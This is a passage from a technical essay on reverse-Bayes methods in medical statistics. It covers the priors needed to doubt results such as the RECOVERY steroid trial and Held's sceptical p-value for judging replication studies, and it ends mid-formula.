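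Under the first three calibrations, stronger results make it harder to defend the belief that the false positive risk is as low as the p-value, because the minimum Bayes factor shrinks more slowly than the p-value. Under the −e p log p calibration, RECOVERY's false positive risk can be as low as its p-value of 0.0002 only if the prior probability of "no effect" was at most 4%. A reader who treats p-values as false positive risks reasons as if every effect had been nearly certain before it was tested.

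### The exact p-value or everything below the threshold?

Colquhoun's figures condition on the exact p-value that the study obtained ("p equals"), whereas many other calculations condition only on its having fallen below some threshold ("p less than"). The likelihood ratio for p ≤ 0.05 is the power divided by the threshold, 0.78/0.05 or 15.6, compared with 2.76 for p = 0.05 exactly. Using the threshold therefore lowers the risk at even prior odds from 27% to 6%. In the reverse direction, it raises the highest allowable prior for "no effect" from 13% to 45%.

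Colquhoun seems clearly right about how to interpret a single study. A reader who knows that p was 0.047 should not think better of the result because the calculation includes p-values of 0.001 that nobody observed. The other calculation suits a reader who wants to know what share of a journal's significant findings are false. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, put that share at 13% for a threshold of 0.05 and below 5% for a threshold of 0.01. This doesn't conflict with Colquhoun's 27%, since most significant results in a well-powered literature have p-values well below 0.05.

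The statistician Stephen Senn (2014) points out in his slides *P Values* that higher power makes a real effect more probable if a reader knows only that the result was significant, but eventually makes it less probable if she knows that the exact p-value was 0.047. With 64 people in each of Colquhoun's groups, p = 0.05 would be 222 times as probable under the null as under the alternative, and the prior probability of no effect would have to be below about 1 in 4,200. This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox again. Colquhoun advises using the power of the actual experiment, because an unrealistic power gives a misleading answer.

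By the same reasoning, *Bayesian interpretation of p values in clinical trials* concludes that when two otherwise similar trials have the same p-value, the larger one often provides weaker evidence. Its estimate is smaller, which counts against an alternative that predicted a large effect. Matthews drew the opposite conclusion from his two invented trials because his sceptic doubted large effects from the start.

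### Can "no effect" have a probability at all?

Every calculation in this section assigns a nonzero prior probability to an effect of exactly zero. In *A more principled use of the p-value?* (2019), the computer scientist Ognjen Arandjelović rejects this. Colquhoun had written that the effect can be exactly zero if both groups get the same pill. Arandjelović replies that no two people can swallow the same pill and that the contents of pills vary. He adds that infinitely many hypotheses could have produced any data, so none of them can have a nonzero probability. He argues that researchers should estimate the probability of an effect large enough to matter.

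The claim about infinitely many hypotheses is mistaken, because a prior can give a single value positive probability, as in the first section's example of a law of nature. The point about pills is better, but it matters less than it seems to. Colquhoun answers that a narrow band around zero gives much the same results, and a quick calculation supports him. If the null allows effects with a standard deviation of a quarter of the standard error, a z-value of 1.96 is only about 9% more likely than under an exact zero. Using an exact zero as an approximation fails in very large studies, where the standard error can be smaller than any difference between pills.

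Senn (2015), in *Double Jeopardy?*, makes a stronger case for leaving p-values alone. With a flat prior and no lump of probability on exactly zero, a positive estimate with p = 0.05 leaves a 2.5% probability that the true effect is zero or negative. With half the prior on exactly zero, the −e p log p calibration gives the null a probability of at least 29%. Because the data are the same, Senn attributes the difference to a disagreement between two kinds of Bayesian rather than a fault in the p-value. He notes that none of the sceptical priors in Spiegelhalter and colleagues' trials had a lump. The interval-based sceptical priors in Matthews's method don't have one either.

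Senn's title refers to his further objection that requiring a posterior probability of 95% before abandoning the null favours the null twice. Jeffreys had already favoured it by giving it a lump of prior probability, so that evidence could make a simple law probable. Senn argues that anyone who accepts the lump should just prefer whichever hypothesis is more probable after seeing the data. The cut-off for the false positive risk is then 50%, and at p = 0.05 the highest prior for "no effect" that meets the cut-off rises from 11% to 71%.

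A required prior means little without its cut-off, because it depends so heavily on that choice. Senn's rule is reasonable for choosing a working model, but a claim of discovery that met it could still have an even chance of being false. In the comments under Senn's post, Colquhoun said that readers may choose any level they like and that 1 in 20 was only an example. But he insisted on putting a lump of prior probability on exactly no effect, because an experimenter wants to rule out that drug and placebo are identical, as they would be for a homeopathic pill. Both agreed that p = 0.05 is weak evidence.

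The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who runs the blog, raised a different objection. If the null and the best-fitting alternative start at even odds, a z-value of 1.96 gives the alternative a probability of 87%. But under that alternative the effect equals the estimate, whereas a significance tester would infer only that there is some effect. This is a fair warning against reading 87% as support for an effect of that size. It doesn't undermine the bound, which uses the best-fitting alternative only because every other one would leave the null more probable.

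### How large should the lump be?

People who accept a lump of prior probability on the null disagree about its size. Colquhoun quotes the statisticians George Casella and Roger Berger, who wrote in 1987 that they would be surprised if most researchers put even a 10% probability on the null, since people rarely run experiments they expect to fail. Colquhoun thinks this gives experimenters too much credit, because most bright ideas turn out to be wrong. He also doubts that a journal would accept a paper whose argument required almost 90% certainty of the effect beforehand. The physiologists Loiselle and Ramchandra, in *A counterview* (2015), called his pessimistic case, a 90% probability of no effect, "wholly unrealistic".

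Casella and Berger's 10% prior probability of no effect is just below the 11% bound. If 10% is right for a field, a p-value of 0.05 in that field can have a false positive risk of 5%, provided the alternative fits the data about as well as the calibration allows. The risk can't be that low if the right figure is 50%. Researchers' confidence in their own experiments is poor evidence for this probability, as the five AIDS experts showed. The proportion of similar hypotheses that have turned out to be true is much better evidence.

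## How can outside evidence show whether the required prior is plausible?

A required prior is a claim about how large an effect is likely to be, so evidence from other studies can support or weaken it. The sceptic who doubts RECOVERY has a normal prior for the log odds ratio, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.09, so she is 95% sure that the odds ratio is between 0.84 and 1.19. A reader can compare that prior with the effects seen for other treatments or in other trials of steroids in COVID-19. Held and colleagues note that the comparison can be informal or use a formal test.

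### What treatments usually do

The Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews collects results from thousands of medical trials. In *Empirical prior distributions for Bayesian meta-analyses of binary and time to event*, Bartoš, Otte and colleagues (2023) fitted a Student's t distribution centred on zero to the pooled log odds ratios from almost 12,000 of its meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes, such as death or relapse. This distribution resembles a normal curve but has heavier tails. They also fitted a curve for each medical field, and the figures below follow from those curves.

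| Distribution of effects | Middle half (odds ratios) | Share between 0.84 and 1.19 |
|---|---|---|
| RECOVERY sceptic's prior | 0.94 to 1.06 | 95% |
| Heart disease | 0.85 to 1.18 | 53% |
| Emergency and critical care | 0.77 to 1.31 | 35% |
| Acute respiratory infections | 0.69 to 1.44 | 26% |
| All fields | 0.65 to 1.54 | 23% |

On the critical-care curve, about one effect in three lowers the odds of the outcome by more than 16%, whereas the sceptic gave such an effect a chance of one in 40. The comparison is somewhat unfair to her, because the curves describe estimates, which chance error spreads out more widely than the true effects. They also cover outcomes of every kind, and deaths are usually harder to prevent than symptoms. But the critical-care curve is nearly four times as wide as her prior, and correcting for both problems would have to remove most of that difference to make her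 prior plausible. A reader who adopted the critical-care curve as a prior would find RECOVERY convincing, with an odds ratio of about 0.63 and an interval from roughly 0.47 to 0.83.

Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, used 23,747 Cochrane trials to estimate the distribution of a trial's true effect divided by its standard error. The variance of this ratio is directly comparable with g. The true effect can't be observed, but a trial's z-value is this ratio plus chance error with a variance of 1. They therefore fitted a mixture of four zero-centred normal distributions to the z-values and subtracted 1 from the variance of each to obtain the distribution of the ratio.

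The narrowest of the resulting curves has a standard deviation of 0.64 and a weight of 32%. The others have standard deviations of 1.38, 2.18 and 5.56. The RECOVERY sceptic's prior has a standard deviation of √0.39, or about 0.62, which is close to that of the narrowest curve. She therefore reasons as if she knew in advance that the trial belonged with the least promising third. Only about 63% of the ratios in the whole mixture fall inside her 95% range.

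As a rough guide, a reader who used this mixture as her prior and applied Bayes' theorem forwards would be convinced, at the usual 95% level, by any trial with a p-value below about 0.011. RECOVERY's p-value is well below that threshold, and under this prior its odds ratio shrinks towards 1, from 0.59 to about 0.66.

Because the prior is proportional to the standard error, however, it implies smaller effects in larger trials. The median effect would be an odds ratio of about 0.89 (or its inverse) for RECOVERY and about 0.77 for the smaller REMAP-CAP. That difference is hard to defend when both trials tested steroids in the same disease, although it makes some sense if planners run large trials when they expect small effects. The curves of Bartoš and colleagues avoid the problem because they describe the odds ratios themselves.

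### Which treatments are similar?

The choice of comparison group can change whether the prior looks plausible. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) used the same scale for 178 placebo-controlled phase 3 trials, which usually follow promising earlier trials. The two curves fitted to these trials have standard deviations of 2.1 and 3.6, so only about 35% of the ratios fall inside the RECOVERY sceptic's range, compared with 63% for Cochrane trials in general. Steroids for COVID-19 are hard to place in either group because they were an old treatment tried in a new disease.

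Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026) argue in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* that everyone knows treatment effects are small before a trial begins. They put the median benefit of drugs that reach phase 3 at roughly 5 to 10 percentage points. In RECOVERY, where 41% of patients without steroids died, reductions of 5 and 10 points correspond to odds ratios of 0.81 and 0.65. These effects are small by the standards of a vague default prior, but both are too large to fall within the sceptic's range.

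Van Zwet and colleagues concede that both Bayesians and their opponents may object to treating a new trial as one more draw from a database of tens of thousands of trials. They suggest using the database for calibration instead. The general distribution gives a lower bound on the probability of success for a reader with specific reasons for optimism, and an upper bound for one with specific reasons for pessimism.

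Sander Greenland went further, comparing default priors to "a one-size-fits-all shoe" in a discussion on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Specifying a prior distribution for a clinical trial* (2008). He recommended "covering" priors, which give substantial probability to every value that anyone involved would take remotely seriously. Someone had proposed a sceptical prior for a trial, with risk ratios from 0.75 to 1.33, and an enthusiastic one, from 0.56 to 1. Greenland replied that each represented a single opinion, and that a policy panel would learn more from one prior covering about 0.5 to 1.4.

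Covering priors help show how far the required prior lies from the middle of informed opinion, but a sceptic only has to defend her own views. Published priors are also weaker evidence than they may seem. *Ketamine versus etomidate as an induction agent for tracheal intubation*, a meta-analysis of deaths among critically ill adults, used a prior that allowed risk ratios from 0.25 to 4, while stating that almost all medical treatments have modest effects at best. The analysts chose that width to give the prior little influence on the result, so it doesn't show that such large effects are common.

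The same database provides some evidence about the prior probability of no effect. Bartoš and colleagues compared models with and without an effect in about 21,800 meta-analyses, starting each time from a 50% probability of no effect. The evidence favoured an effect in 47% of them, and the average posterior probability of no effect was 44%. If a reader takes 44% as her prior for RECOVERY, her false positive risk depends on the effect sizes she expects. With effects like those on the critical-care curve, the Bayes factor is about 1/120 and the risk is below 1%. With the narrower prior that gave a Bayes factor of 1/10, 44% exceeds the required 34%, and the risk is about 7%.

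That 44% depends a good deal on the 50% it started from. By contrast, *How large should the next study be?*, which uses the Cochrane mixture, reports a probability of zero that an effect is exactly zero. The mixture is made of continuous curves, so it could give exactly zero a positive probability only if one of the curves had zero width. Data can barely distinguish an effect of zero from one too small to detect, and the answer depends largely on the choice of model. Later versions of the data set include more than 68,000 studies, according to Huber (2026), in *Estimating the historical minimum false-positive risk of statistically significant reported outcomes*, but more studies won't settle how often effects are exactly zero.

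### A prior as an imaginary study

A prior with a standard deviation of 0.09 on the log odds ratio scale means little to most doctors. In 2006 Greenland showed how to restate such a prior as the results of an imaginary study. He illustrated the method with large observational studies in epidemiology.

The translation relies on the formula for the variance of a log odds ratio, which is the sum of 1 divided by each of the four counts: deaths and survivors in each arm. For a prior centred on zero, both arms must have the same number of deaths m and of survivors n. The variance is then 2/m + 2/n. Setting this equal to the prior variance τ², and requiring the same death rate R as in the real trial, gives

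m = 2 / (τ²(1 − R)) and n = m(1 − R)/R

If deaths are rare, 1 − R is close to 1, so m is about 2/τ². For RECOVERY, τ² is 0.0082 and R is 37.5%, which gives the imaginary trial described earlier, with 389 deaths and 648 survivors in each arm.

A reader can compare the sceptic's prior with the evidence from other trials. The prior is equivalent to a trial with 2,074 patients, 778 deaths and no difference between the arms. The other six trials of steroids in COVID-19 that Held and colleagues list had a total of 696 patients and 269 deaths, and their pooled result leaned towards a benefit. The sceptic's prior is more than three times as precise as the evidence from those six trials.

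The number of patients is easier to picture than the precision, but it depends on the assumed death rate. If 10% of patients died instead of 37.5%, the same prior would be equivalent to about 2,700 patients per arm. Similarly, in *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies*, on treatments for a complication of Crohn's disease, one prior is equivalent to 5 or 22 patients, depending on how variable the responses are. Anyone who reports an equivalent number of patients should therefore also give the assumed event rate.

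### Evidence from a different disease

The imaginary trial has the right patients, the right drug and no bias. A sceptic defending her prior with real evidence may have to rely on trials of steroids in other diseases, which should count for less than the imaginary trial.

Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, measured how much less evidence counts when it comes from a different group of patients. They were planning a trial of two drugs for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels in children. Nobody had run a trial in children with this disease, but fifteen experts agreed on a prior for the difference between the drugs that held as much information as 39 patients per arm. The experts then considered a trial of the same two drugs in a related disease, with 70 patients per arm, nearly all of them adults. Before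 seeing its results, they judged how far remission rates might differ between the two groups of patients. Given those judgements, the 70 patients per arm provided only as much information about the treatment effect as 9 per arm would have in the planned trial.

This discount of about eight to one is not fixed. A rough calculation from the experts' answers suggests that even a trial of unlimited size in the adult disease would have counted for no more than about ten patients per arm. Adding patients to the adult trial reduces chance error but not the doubt about whether its results apply to children.

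The same limit applies to RECOVERY's sceptic. However many trials of steroids in other diseases she cites, they can justify a prior standard deviation of 0.09 only if the effect of steroids varies between diseases by less than that. Even trials of the same question often differ by more. Of the 233 critical-care meta-analyses that Bartoš and colleagues used, 152 showed measurable variation between trials, and the curve fitted to that variation has its median at a standard deviation of about 0.3. Earlier trials alone would therefore rarely justify a prior this narrow, though a sceptic could also appeal to biology, for example by arguing that steroids cannot affect the process that kills these patients.

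### How many null studies could be missing?

A sceptic may suppose that there are many small unpublished studies, rather than imagining one large study. The fail-safe N, which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed and Michael Rosenberg later refined, is the number of such studies needed to make a pooled result non-significant. The calculation assumes that the missing studies found no effect on average and were as precise as the average published one.

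The link to the sceptical prior is short enough to derive. Adding N such studies to n published ones multiplies the total precision by (n + N)/n and divides the pooled estimate by the same amount. The z-value therefore shrinks by a factor of √(n/(n + N)). It reaches z_crit when

N = n × (z²/z_crit² − 1) = n/g

where g is the relative variance of the prior required to doubt the pooled result. For the seven steroid trials, z is −3.81 and g is 0.36, so N is 19.5. Standard software gives 20 because it rounds up to a whole study.

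Held and colleagues point out that the fail-safe N neither detects nor corrects publication bias. How reassuring it is also depends on what the missing trials are assumed to be like. It counts trials of average precision, which is high here because RECOVERY provides more than half of the seven trials' total. Unpublished trials are more likely to resemble COVID STEROID, which had 29 patients, and about 200 trials of that size would be needed to provide the same precision. But the missing trials may not average zero effect, because people who suppress results tend to suppress unwelcome ones. If the missing trials had found on average that steroids raised the odds of death by 22%, five trials of average precision would be enough, or about 50 the size of COVID STEROID.

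Published results alone can't show how many studies are missing. A *Letter to the Editor* in the statistics magazine CHANCE calls this a missing-data problem that has no solution without priors. The analyst then has to vary her assumptions about what is missing or put an informative prior on it. Using outside evidence to settle an argument about priors may therefore require another prior.

Selective publication usually makes sceptics' priors look less plausible than they should, because it removes small and null effects from the record. Even without selective publication, significant estimates tend to be too large, because estimates inflated by chance are more likely to reach significance. Van Zwet and colleagues found that the typical Cochrane trial had only a 13% chance of detecting the true effect. An estimate that was just significant typically overstated the true effect by a factor of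 about 1.7. A reader who tests a sceptic's prior against a single striking earlier trial should first shrink that trial's estimate.

The bias seems moderate across the Cochrane database as a whole. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) estimated the strength of selection from the z-values. Its intervals included no selection, with upper limits at which significant trials were two to three times as likely to appear as non-significant ones. If the true factor were three, a rough reweighting would raise the share of effects inside the RECOVERY sceptic's range from 63% to about three-quarters, still short of the 95% her prior requires.

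### Box's check

Comparing ranges by eye is awkward when the outside evidence is uncertain. In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed the prior-predictive check, a formal test of whether an observed estimate would be surprising if a given prior were true.

Suppose the prior for the effect is normal with mean μ and variance τ², and an outside study has estimate m and standard error s. If the prior is right, the estimate differs from μ for two reasons: the true effect varies around μ with variance τ², and the estimate varies around the true effect with variance s². The variances add, so the test statistic is

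t = (m − μ) / √(τ² + s²)

The check's p-value is the probability of a value at least this far from zero in either direction. A small p-value indicates prior-data conflict, meaning that the data fall far in the tails of the distribution the prior predicts.

Held and colleagues use the check to see whether the steroid trials agree with each other. They predict each trial from the pooled result of the others, and for RECOVERY they get t = −1.24 and p = 0.22. This is a test of the assumption that all seven trials share one effect, and the sceptic's prior plays no part in it. But their figures are enough to test her as well. Without RECOVERY, the other six trials pool to a log odds ratio of −0.26 with a precision of 36.1, or a variance of 0.0277. Her prior has mean 0 and variance 0.0082, so

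t = −0.26 / √(0.0082 + 0.0277) = −1.37

and p is about 0.17. If her prior were right, six trials of this size would produce a pooled result at least this far from zero about one time in six. The outside evidence leans against her without refuting her.

In 2006 Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov refined the check to separate a bad prior from a bad model. When the check uses the full data, a poor result may mean only that the model is wrong because the trials don't share a common effect. They therefore based the check on a sufficient statistic, a summary that contains all the information in the data about the unknown effect. For normal estimates of one common effect, the pooled estimate is such a summary, so the calculation above already follows their advice.

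The estimates from the six steroid trials vary around their pooled value about as much as chance would predict (p = 0.35). Testing all six against the sceptic's prior at once, instead of testing the pooled value, mixes this variation with the evidence about the prior and raises the p-value from 0.17 to about 0.28. In another set of trials, large differences between the estimates could make a plausible prior look implausible.

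According to Sokolova and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration's 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian trials includes similar precautions for sponsors who build a prior from earlier data. Sponsors have to quantify the prior's influence, for instance as an equivalent number of patients, and show that their conclusions would still hold if the prior and the data conflicted.

### When no conflict means little

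The check can only detect a bad prior if the outside evidence is precise enough, so p = 0.17 does not by itself show that the sceptic's prior is plausible. COVID STEROID found four times the odds of death with steroids, whereas the sceptic was 95% sure that they changed the odds by less than about a fifth. Yet the check gives p = 0.14 for this trial, because its standard error is so large. To conflict with her prior at the 5% level, the trial would have needed an odds ratio below 0.16 or above 6.2.

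The six trials together were more informative. They would have conflicted with her prior if their pooled odds ratio had been 0.69 or lower. If the true odds ratio was 0.59, as RECOVERY estimated, the chance of such a result was about 83%, so its absence is some reason to think that RECOVERY overestimated the benefit. If the true odds ratio was 0.74, still a large benefit, the chance was only about 33%.

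It is more useful to check whether the evidence fits a rival prior better than to check whether it conflicts with the sceptic's prior. An obvious rival is the critical-care curve. The pooled result of the six trials was about 1.1 times as probable under the sceptic's prior as under that curve, which is almost no evidence either way. So, outside RECOVERY, the direct evidence on steroids in COVID-19 barely helps to decide between expecting tiny effects and expecting ordinary ones. The case against the sceptic depends mostly on the record of other treatments, and therefore on whether steroids are similar enough to them for that record to apply.

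### Counting evidence once

Evidence used to test a prior must not already be part of the finding under dispute. A reader can use the six smaller trials to test a prior for RECOVERY, but not to test the prior required to doubt the pooled result of all seven, because that result already includes them. Using them again would count the same patients twice. Outside evidence on the pooled result has to come from later trials or other diseases.

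The sceptic must likewise say whether her prior describes her belief before or after the six trials. If it was before, she should learn from them too. Combining her prior with all seven trials gives an odds ratio of 0.84 and an interval from 0.74 to 0.97, which convinces her. RECOVERY alone left her just undecided, so even weak further evidence in the same direction is enough to convince her.

If her prior already takes account of the six trials, we can work out what she must have believed before them by using the rules for removing a study from a pooled result. Taking the six trials out leaves a precision of about 86 and a mean of 0.11, or an odds ratio of 1.12. She must therefore have been about 85% sure that steroids increase deaths, because the six trials leaned towards a benefit and still only brought her estimate down to zero. Someone might defend that view with evidence of harm from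 steroids in other viral infections, but a fair-minded sceptic with no opinion about the direction of the effect would not hold it.

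## How does a replication study put the required prior to the test?

A replication study is usually the most relevant outside evidence about a required prior. Held (2018), in *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies*, bases a method for judging replications on this idea. The analyst finds the sceptical prior that makes the original result unconvincing, then applies the prior-predictive check from the previous section to the replication's estimate. Held calls the replication a success if its estimate would be surprising under that prior.

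The usual alternative is to require statistical significance in both studies. *A Fresh Look at the Two-Study Paradigm* (Held, 2019) quotes drug regulators as asking for "at least two adequate and well-controlled studies, each convincing on its own". In practice, this "two-trials rule" means a one-sided p-value of at most 0.025 in each study. (A one-sided p-value counts only results in the predicted direction, so it is half the two-sided p-value when the estimate is in that direction.) Two p-values of 0.024 pass the rule, while 0.026 and 0.001 fail it, although the second pair is stronger evidence. The rule also doesn't require the two effects to be similar in size.

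### A worked pair

In Held's main example, the original estimate is 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.89 and a two-sided p-value of 0.0005. The replication's estimate is 0.33, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.65 and a p-value of 0.046. These figures closely match a pair of studies from a large psychology replication project. Each study had 41 participants, and the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.32.

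The original interval gives a scepticism limit of

S = (0.89 − 0.25)² / (4√(0.89 × 0.25)) = 0.22

so the sceptic was 95% sure that the effect lay between −0.22 and 0.22. The z-values are 3.49 and 2.00, the standard errors are equal, and the relative prior variance g is 0.46. The check therefore gives

t = 2.00 / √(1 + 0.46) = 1.65

with a p-value of 0.098. Both studies are significant at the 5% level, yet the replication does not succeed at that level.

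Matthews had suggested checking whether the replication's estimate exceeds S. The original finding is credible by that standard, since the estimate is 0.33 and S is 0.22. Held objects that this check treats the estimate as exact.

### The sceptical p-value

The choice of α determines both the sceptic's prior and how strongly the replication must conflict with that prior to succeed. At α = 0.10 the check gives a p-value of 0.078, so the same replication succeeds. Held's sceptical p-value is the smallest α at which a replication succeeds, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a level in advance.

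Let z_o and z_r be the z-values of the original and the replication, and let c be the original variance divided by the replication variance. In most designs c is also the replication's sample size divided by the original's. The sceptic's prior has variance σ_o²/(z_o²/z_crit² − 1), where σ_o is the original standard error. Substituting this into the check shows that success requires

z_r² / (1 + c/(z_o²/z_crit² − 1)) ≥ z_crit²

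which rearranges to

(z_o²/z_crit² − 1)(z_r²/z_crit² − 1) ≥ c

Raising z_crit makes both brackets smaller. The highest value that still allows success, z_S, therefore turns the inequality into an equation:

(z_o²/z_S² − 1)(z_r²/z_S² − 1) = c

The sceptical p-value is the p-value that corresponds to z_S. Both brackets must be positive, so z_S is smaller than either z-value and the sceptical p-value is larger than either ordinary p-value.

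When the studies are equally precise, c is 1. Multiplying out the brackets leaves a 1 on each side, and these cancel to give

z_S² = z_o²z_r² / (z_o² + z_r²)

For the worked pair, this is 12.19 × 3.99 / (12.19 + 3.99) = 3.0, so z_S is 1.73 and the two-sided sceptical p-value is 0.083.

For any other c, let A be the average of z_o² and z_r². The solution is then

z_S² = [√(A² + (c − 1)z_o²z_r²) − A] / (c − 1)

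If we treat the six smaller steroid trials together as a replication of RECOVERY, c is 0.76 and the sceptical p-value is about 0.14.

### Why a shrunken effect counts against a replication

Suppose both studies have a two-sided p-value of 0.01. The sceptical p-value is 0.069 if their estimates are equal, 0.14 if the replication's estimate is half the original, and 0.035 if it is twice the original.

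A replication with half the effect must be four times as large to reach the same p-value. The extra participants show more clearly that the effect isn't zero, but the sceptic already believed it was probably small, and a precise estimate of a small effect agrees with her. In an extremely large replication, chance error is negligible, and success simply requires an estimate beyond the scepticism limit. The two-trials rule has no such minimum, so even a trivial effect will pass if the replication is large enough.

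The method also treats the two studies differently. Unless c is 1, swapping the original and the replication changes the sceptical p-value, whereas a meta-analysis gives the same pooled result in either order. Held defends the asymmetry by arguing that people who replicate a study are asking whether to take the original at face value. That seems right for most replication projects, where the original had to get through a journal's selection and the replication did not.

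### The first version was too strict

Held applied the method to 73 pairs of studies from the psychology project. Of the 65 significant original findings, 21 had a significant replication, but only 11 of the 73 replications succeeded under Held's method at the two-sided 5% level. One of the pairs that failed had p-values of 0.003 and 0.045, but the correlation had fallen from 0.35 to 0.15, and the sceptical p-value was 0.14.

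Success was almost impossible when the original finding was borderline, because the prior required to doubt such a finding is so vague that hardly any result can conflict with it. Pawel and Held calculate that with an original z-value of 2 and a replication twice the size, the new estimate would have to be 4.87 times the original one for the replication to succeed.

Held, Micheloud and Pawel (2020), in *The assessment of replication success based on relative effect size*, therefore relaxed the threshold. Let K be z_o²/z_crit². In an extremely large replication, the smallest successful estimate, as a fraction of the original, is the scepticism limit divided by the original estimate:

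1/√(K(K − 1))

At the old threshold, K is close to 1 for a borderline finding, so this fraction grows without limit. They chose a new threshold at which the fraction equals 1 for an original result that is only just significant. This requires K(K − 1) = 1, so K is the golden ratio, about 1.618. The critical z-value falls from 1.96 to 1.96/√1.618, or 1.54, and the one-sided level rises from 0.025 to 0.062, which they call the golden level. An original result with a one-sided p-value between 0.025 and 0.062 can now succeed, but only if the replication finds a larger effect.

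They then compared this version with the two-trials rule on 143 pairs from four projects.

| Project | Pairs | Median replication effect, as a fraction of the original | Pass two-trials rule | Succeed at golden level | Verdicts that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 73 | 0.29 | 21 | 22 | 3 |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 0.67 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Social sciences | 21 | 0.52 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
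| Experimental philosophy | 31 | 0.86 | 23 | 22 | 1 |

The golden level and the two-trials rule give different verdicts on only six replications. Two succeed at the golden level even though one study in each pair just missed significance. In one of these pairs, the original had a one-sided p-value of 0.028 and the replication found an effect 28% larger. The other four pass the two-trials rule but fail at the golden level. In each, the replication found about half the original effect or less, with a sample between 2.6 and 9.4 times as large.

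The most extreme case is a study of memory by Pyc and Rawson. The original effect was 0.40, and a replication with nine times the sample found an effect of 0.15, with a one-sided p-value of 0.004. Alexander Ly and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers had called the sceptical p-value "stubborn" because in such cases it can stay too high for the replication to count as a success, however strong the new evidence for an effect is. Held and colleagues accept the description but answer that the method is meant to confirm the original claim and does not combine the evidence from the two studies.

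The verdict of "no success" is reasonable, but it reflects the weakness of the original study as much as the result of the replication. There probably is an effect, since pooling the two memory studies gives an estimate of about 0.17 with a two-sided p-value of about 0.001. But to doubt the first study at the original 2.5% level, the sceptic had to allow for effects as large as 0.59, so a replication that found 0.15 could not have surprised her.

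### Controlling the rate of false successes

Regulators want to know how often a pair of studies will pass a rule for success when there is no effect. With a threshold of 0.025 in each of two independent studies, a pair passes the two-trials rule with probability 0.025², or once in 1,600 pairs. For studies of equal size, only about one pair in 45,000 passed under the first version of the sceptical p-value. At the golden level, about one in 1,900 passes, but this rate rises above the two-trials rate if the replication is much smaller than the original.

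*Assessing replicability with the sceptical p-value* (Micheloud, Balabdaoui and Held, 2022) recalibrated the measure so that the false-positive rate is exactly 0.025² for every ratio of sample sizes, c. The recalibration uses the distribution of z_S² when neither study has a real effect. For c = 1, 4z_S² then follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared z-value. Other values of c need numerical integration. The probability of a value at least as large as the observed one is divided by four, because both estimates point in the predicted direction in only one of four equally likely combinations of signs. The square root of the result is the "controlled" sceptical p-value, which the analyst compares with 0.025.

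The controlled version also detects real effects more often than the two-trials rule does. If the original study has 80% power and the replication is twice as large, the chance that the pair of studies succeeds is 87%, compared with 78% under the rule.

The choice of version can change whether a pair succeeds. The table applies each version to Held's worked pair, the memory study and two economics studies. All p-values are one-sided, and a pair succeeds if its value is at most 0.025.

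| Pair | Replication effect, as a fraction of the original | Two-trials rule (larger p-value) | First version | Golden version, rescaled | Controlled version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked pair | 0.6 | 0.023 | 0.042 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Pyc and Rawson | 0.4 | 0.011 | 0.11 | 0.061 | 0.013 |
| Ambrus and Greiner | 0.7 | 0.027 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.024 |
| Ericson and Fuster | 0.6 | 0.027 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.032 |

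The pair of studies Held used to show that his method is stricter than significance alone succeeds under both later versions. The two economics pairs get the same result under the two-trials rule, but only one succeeds under the controlled version. Ambrus and Greiner's p-values were 0.027 and 0.006, so a strong replication made up for an original that just missed the threshold. Ericson and Fuster's were 0.015 and 0.027, and neither result was strong enough to make up for the other.

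The memory study shows a drawback of recalibration, since it now succeeds even though the effect shrank by more than 60%. Micheloud and colleagues acknowledge that the controlled version no longer reliably penalises shrinkage when the replication is large, and conclude that exact error control and a penalty for small effects "are two competing goals that cannot be achieved by a single criterion".

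The overall rate also assumes that neither study has a real effect. If only the original effect is real, perhaps because it depends on something particular to that laboratory, the chance of a false success can reach 14% when the replication is ten times as large as the original. Micheloud and colleagues reply that replicators need such large samples only for weak original results, which seldom replicate successfully. If replicators choose a sample size that gives 80% to 95% power to detect the original effect, the chance of a false success, given the original result, stays below 5%.

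Held, Pawel and Micheloud (2024), in *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values*, describe an even simpler rule with the same overall error rate. Under this rule, a replication succeeds if the two one-sided p-values add up to no more than √2 × 0.025, or about 0.035. A weighted form counts the replication's p-value twice and allows a total of 0.05, to guard against bias in the original study. The unweighted sum gives the same verdict as the controlled sceptical p-value for all four pairs in the table, and it needs no prior. The main reason to use the reverse-Bayes method is therefore that it takes effect size into account, which the golden version does better than the controlled one.

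Köppe, Micheloud and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations*, applied the controlled version to medicine. They used 29 randomised trials that an American project called RCT DUPLICATE had tried to reproduce from insurance claims, by matching patients who had received one treatment with similar patients who had received another. Eighteen of the trials aimed to show that a treatment was not worse than its comparator by more than a set margin. For these, they centred the sceptic's prior on the margin instead of on zero. The results were broadly similar to those of the two-trials rule but tended to show more evidence for treatment effects.

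An asymmetric method suits this setting because a randomised trial and an analysis of insurance records are not interchangeable. But the check assumes that the replication's estimate is wrong only by chance. Matching on more than 120 patient characteristics reduces other errors but doesn't rule them out. If doctors gave the newer drug to healthier patients, the resulting bias could make the estimate conflict with the sceptic's prior, and the replication would then count as a success.

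### The sceptic against an advocate

The sceptical p-value can show that the sceptic predicted the replication badly, but not that anyone else predicted it better. Pawel and Held therefore give her an opponent, an advocate who takes the original result at face value. His prior is normal, centred on the original estimate, with the original standard error as its standard deviation. (Matthews's advocate, by contrast, was trying to rescue a non-significant result.)

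The analyst first finds the sceptical prior that puts the original study's Bayes factor at a cut-off γ, as before. A second Bayes factor then compares how well the sceptic and the advocate predicted the replication's estimate θ̂_r. With θ̂_o as the original estimate and σ_r as the replication's standard error, it is

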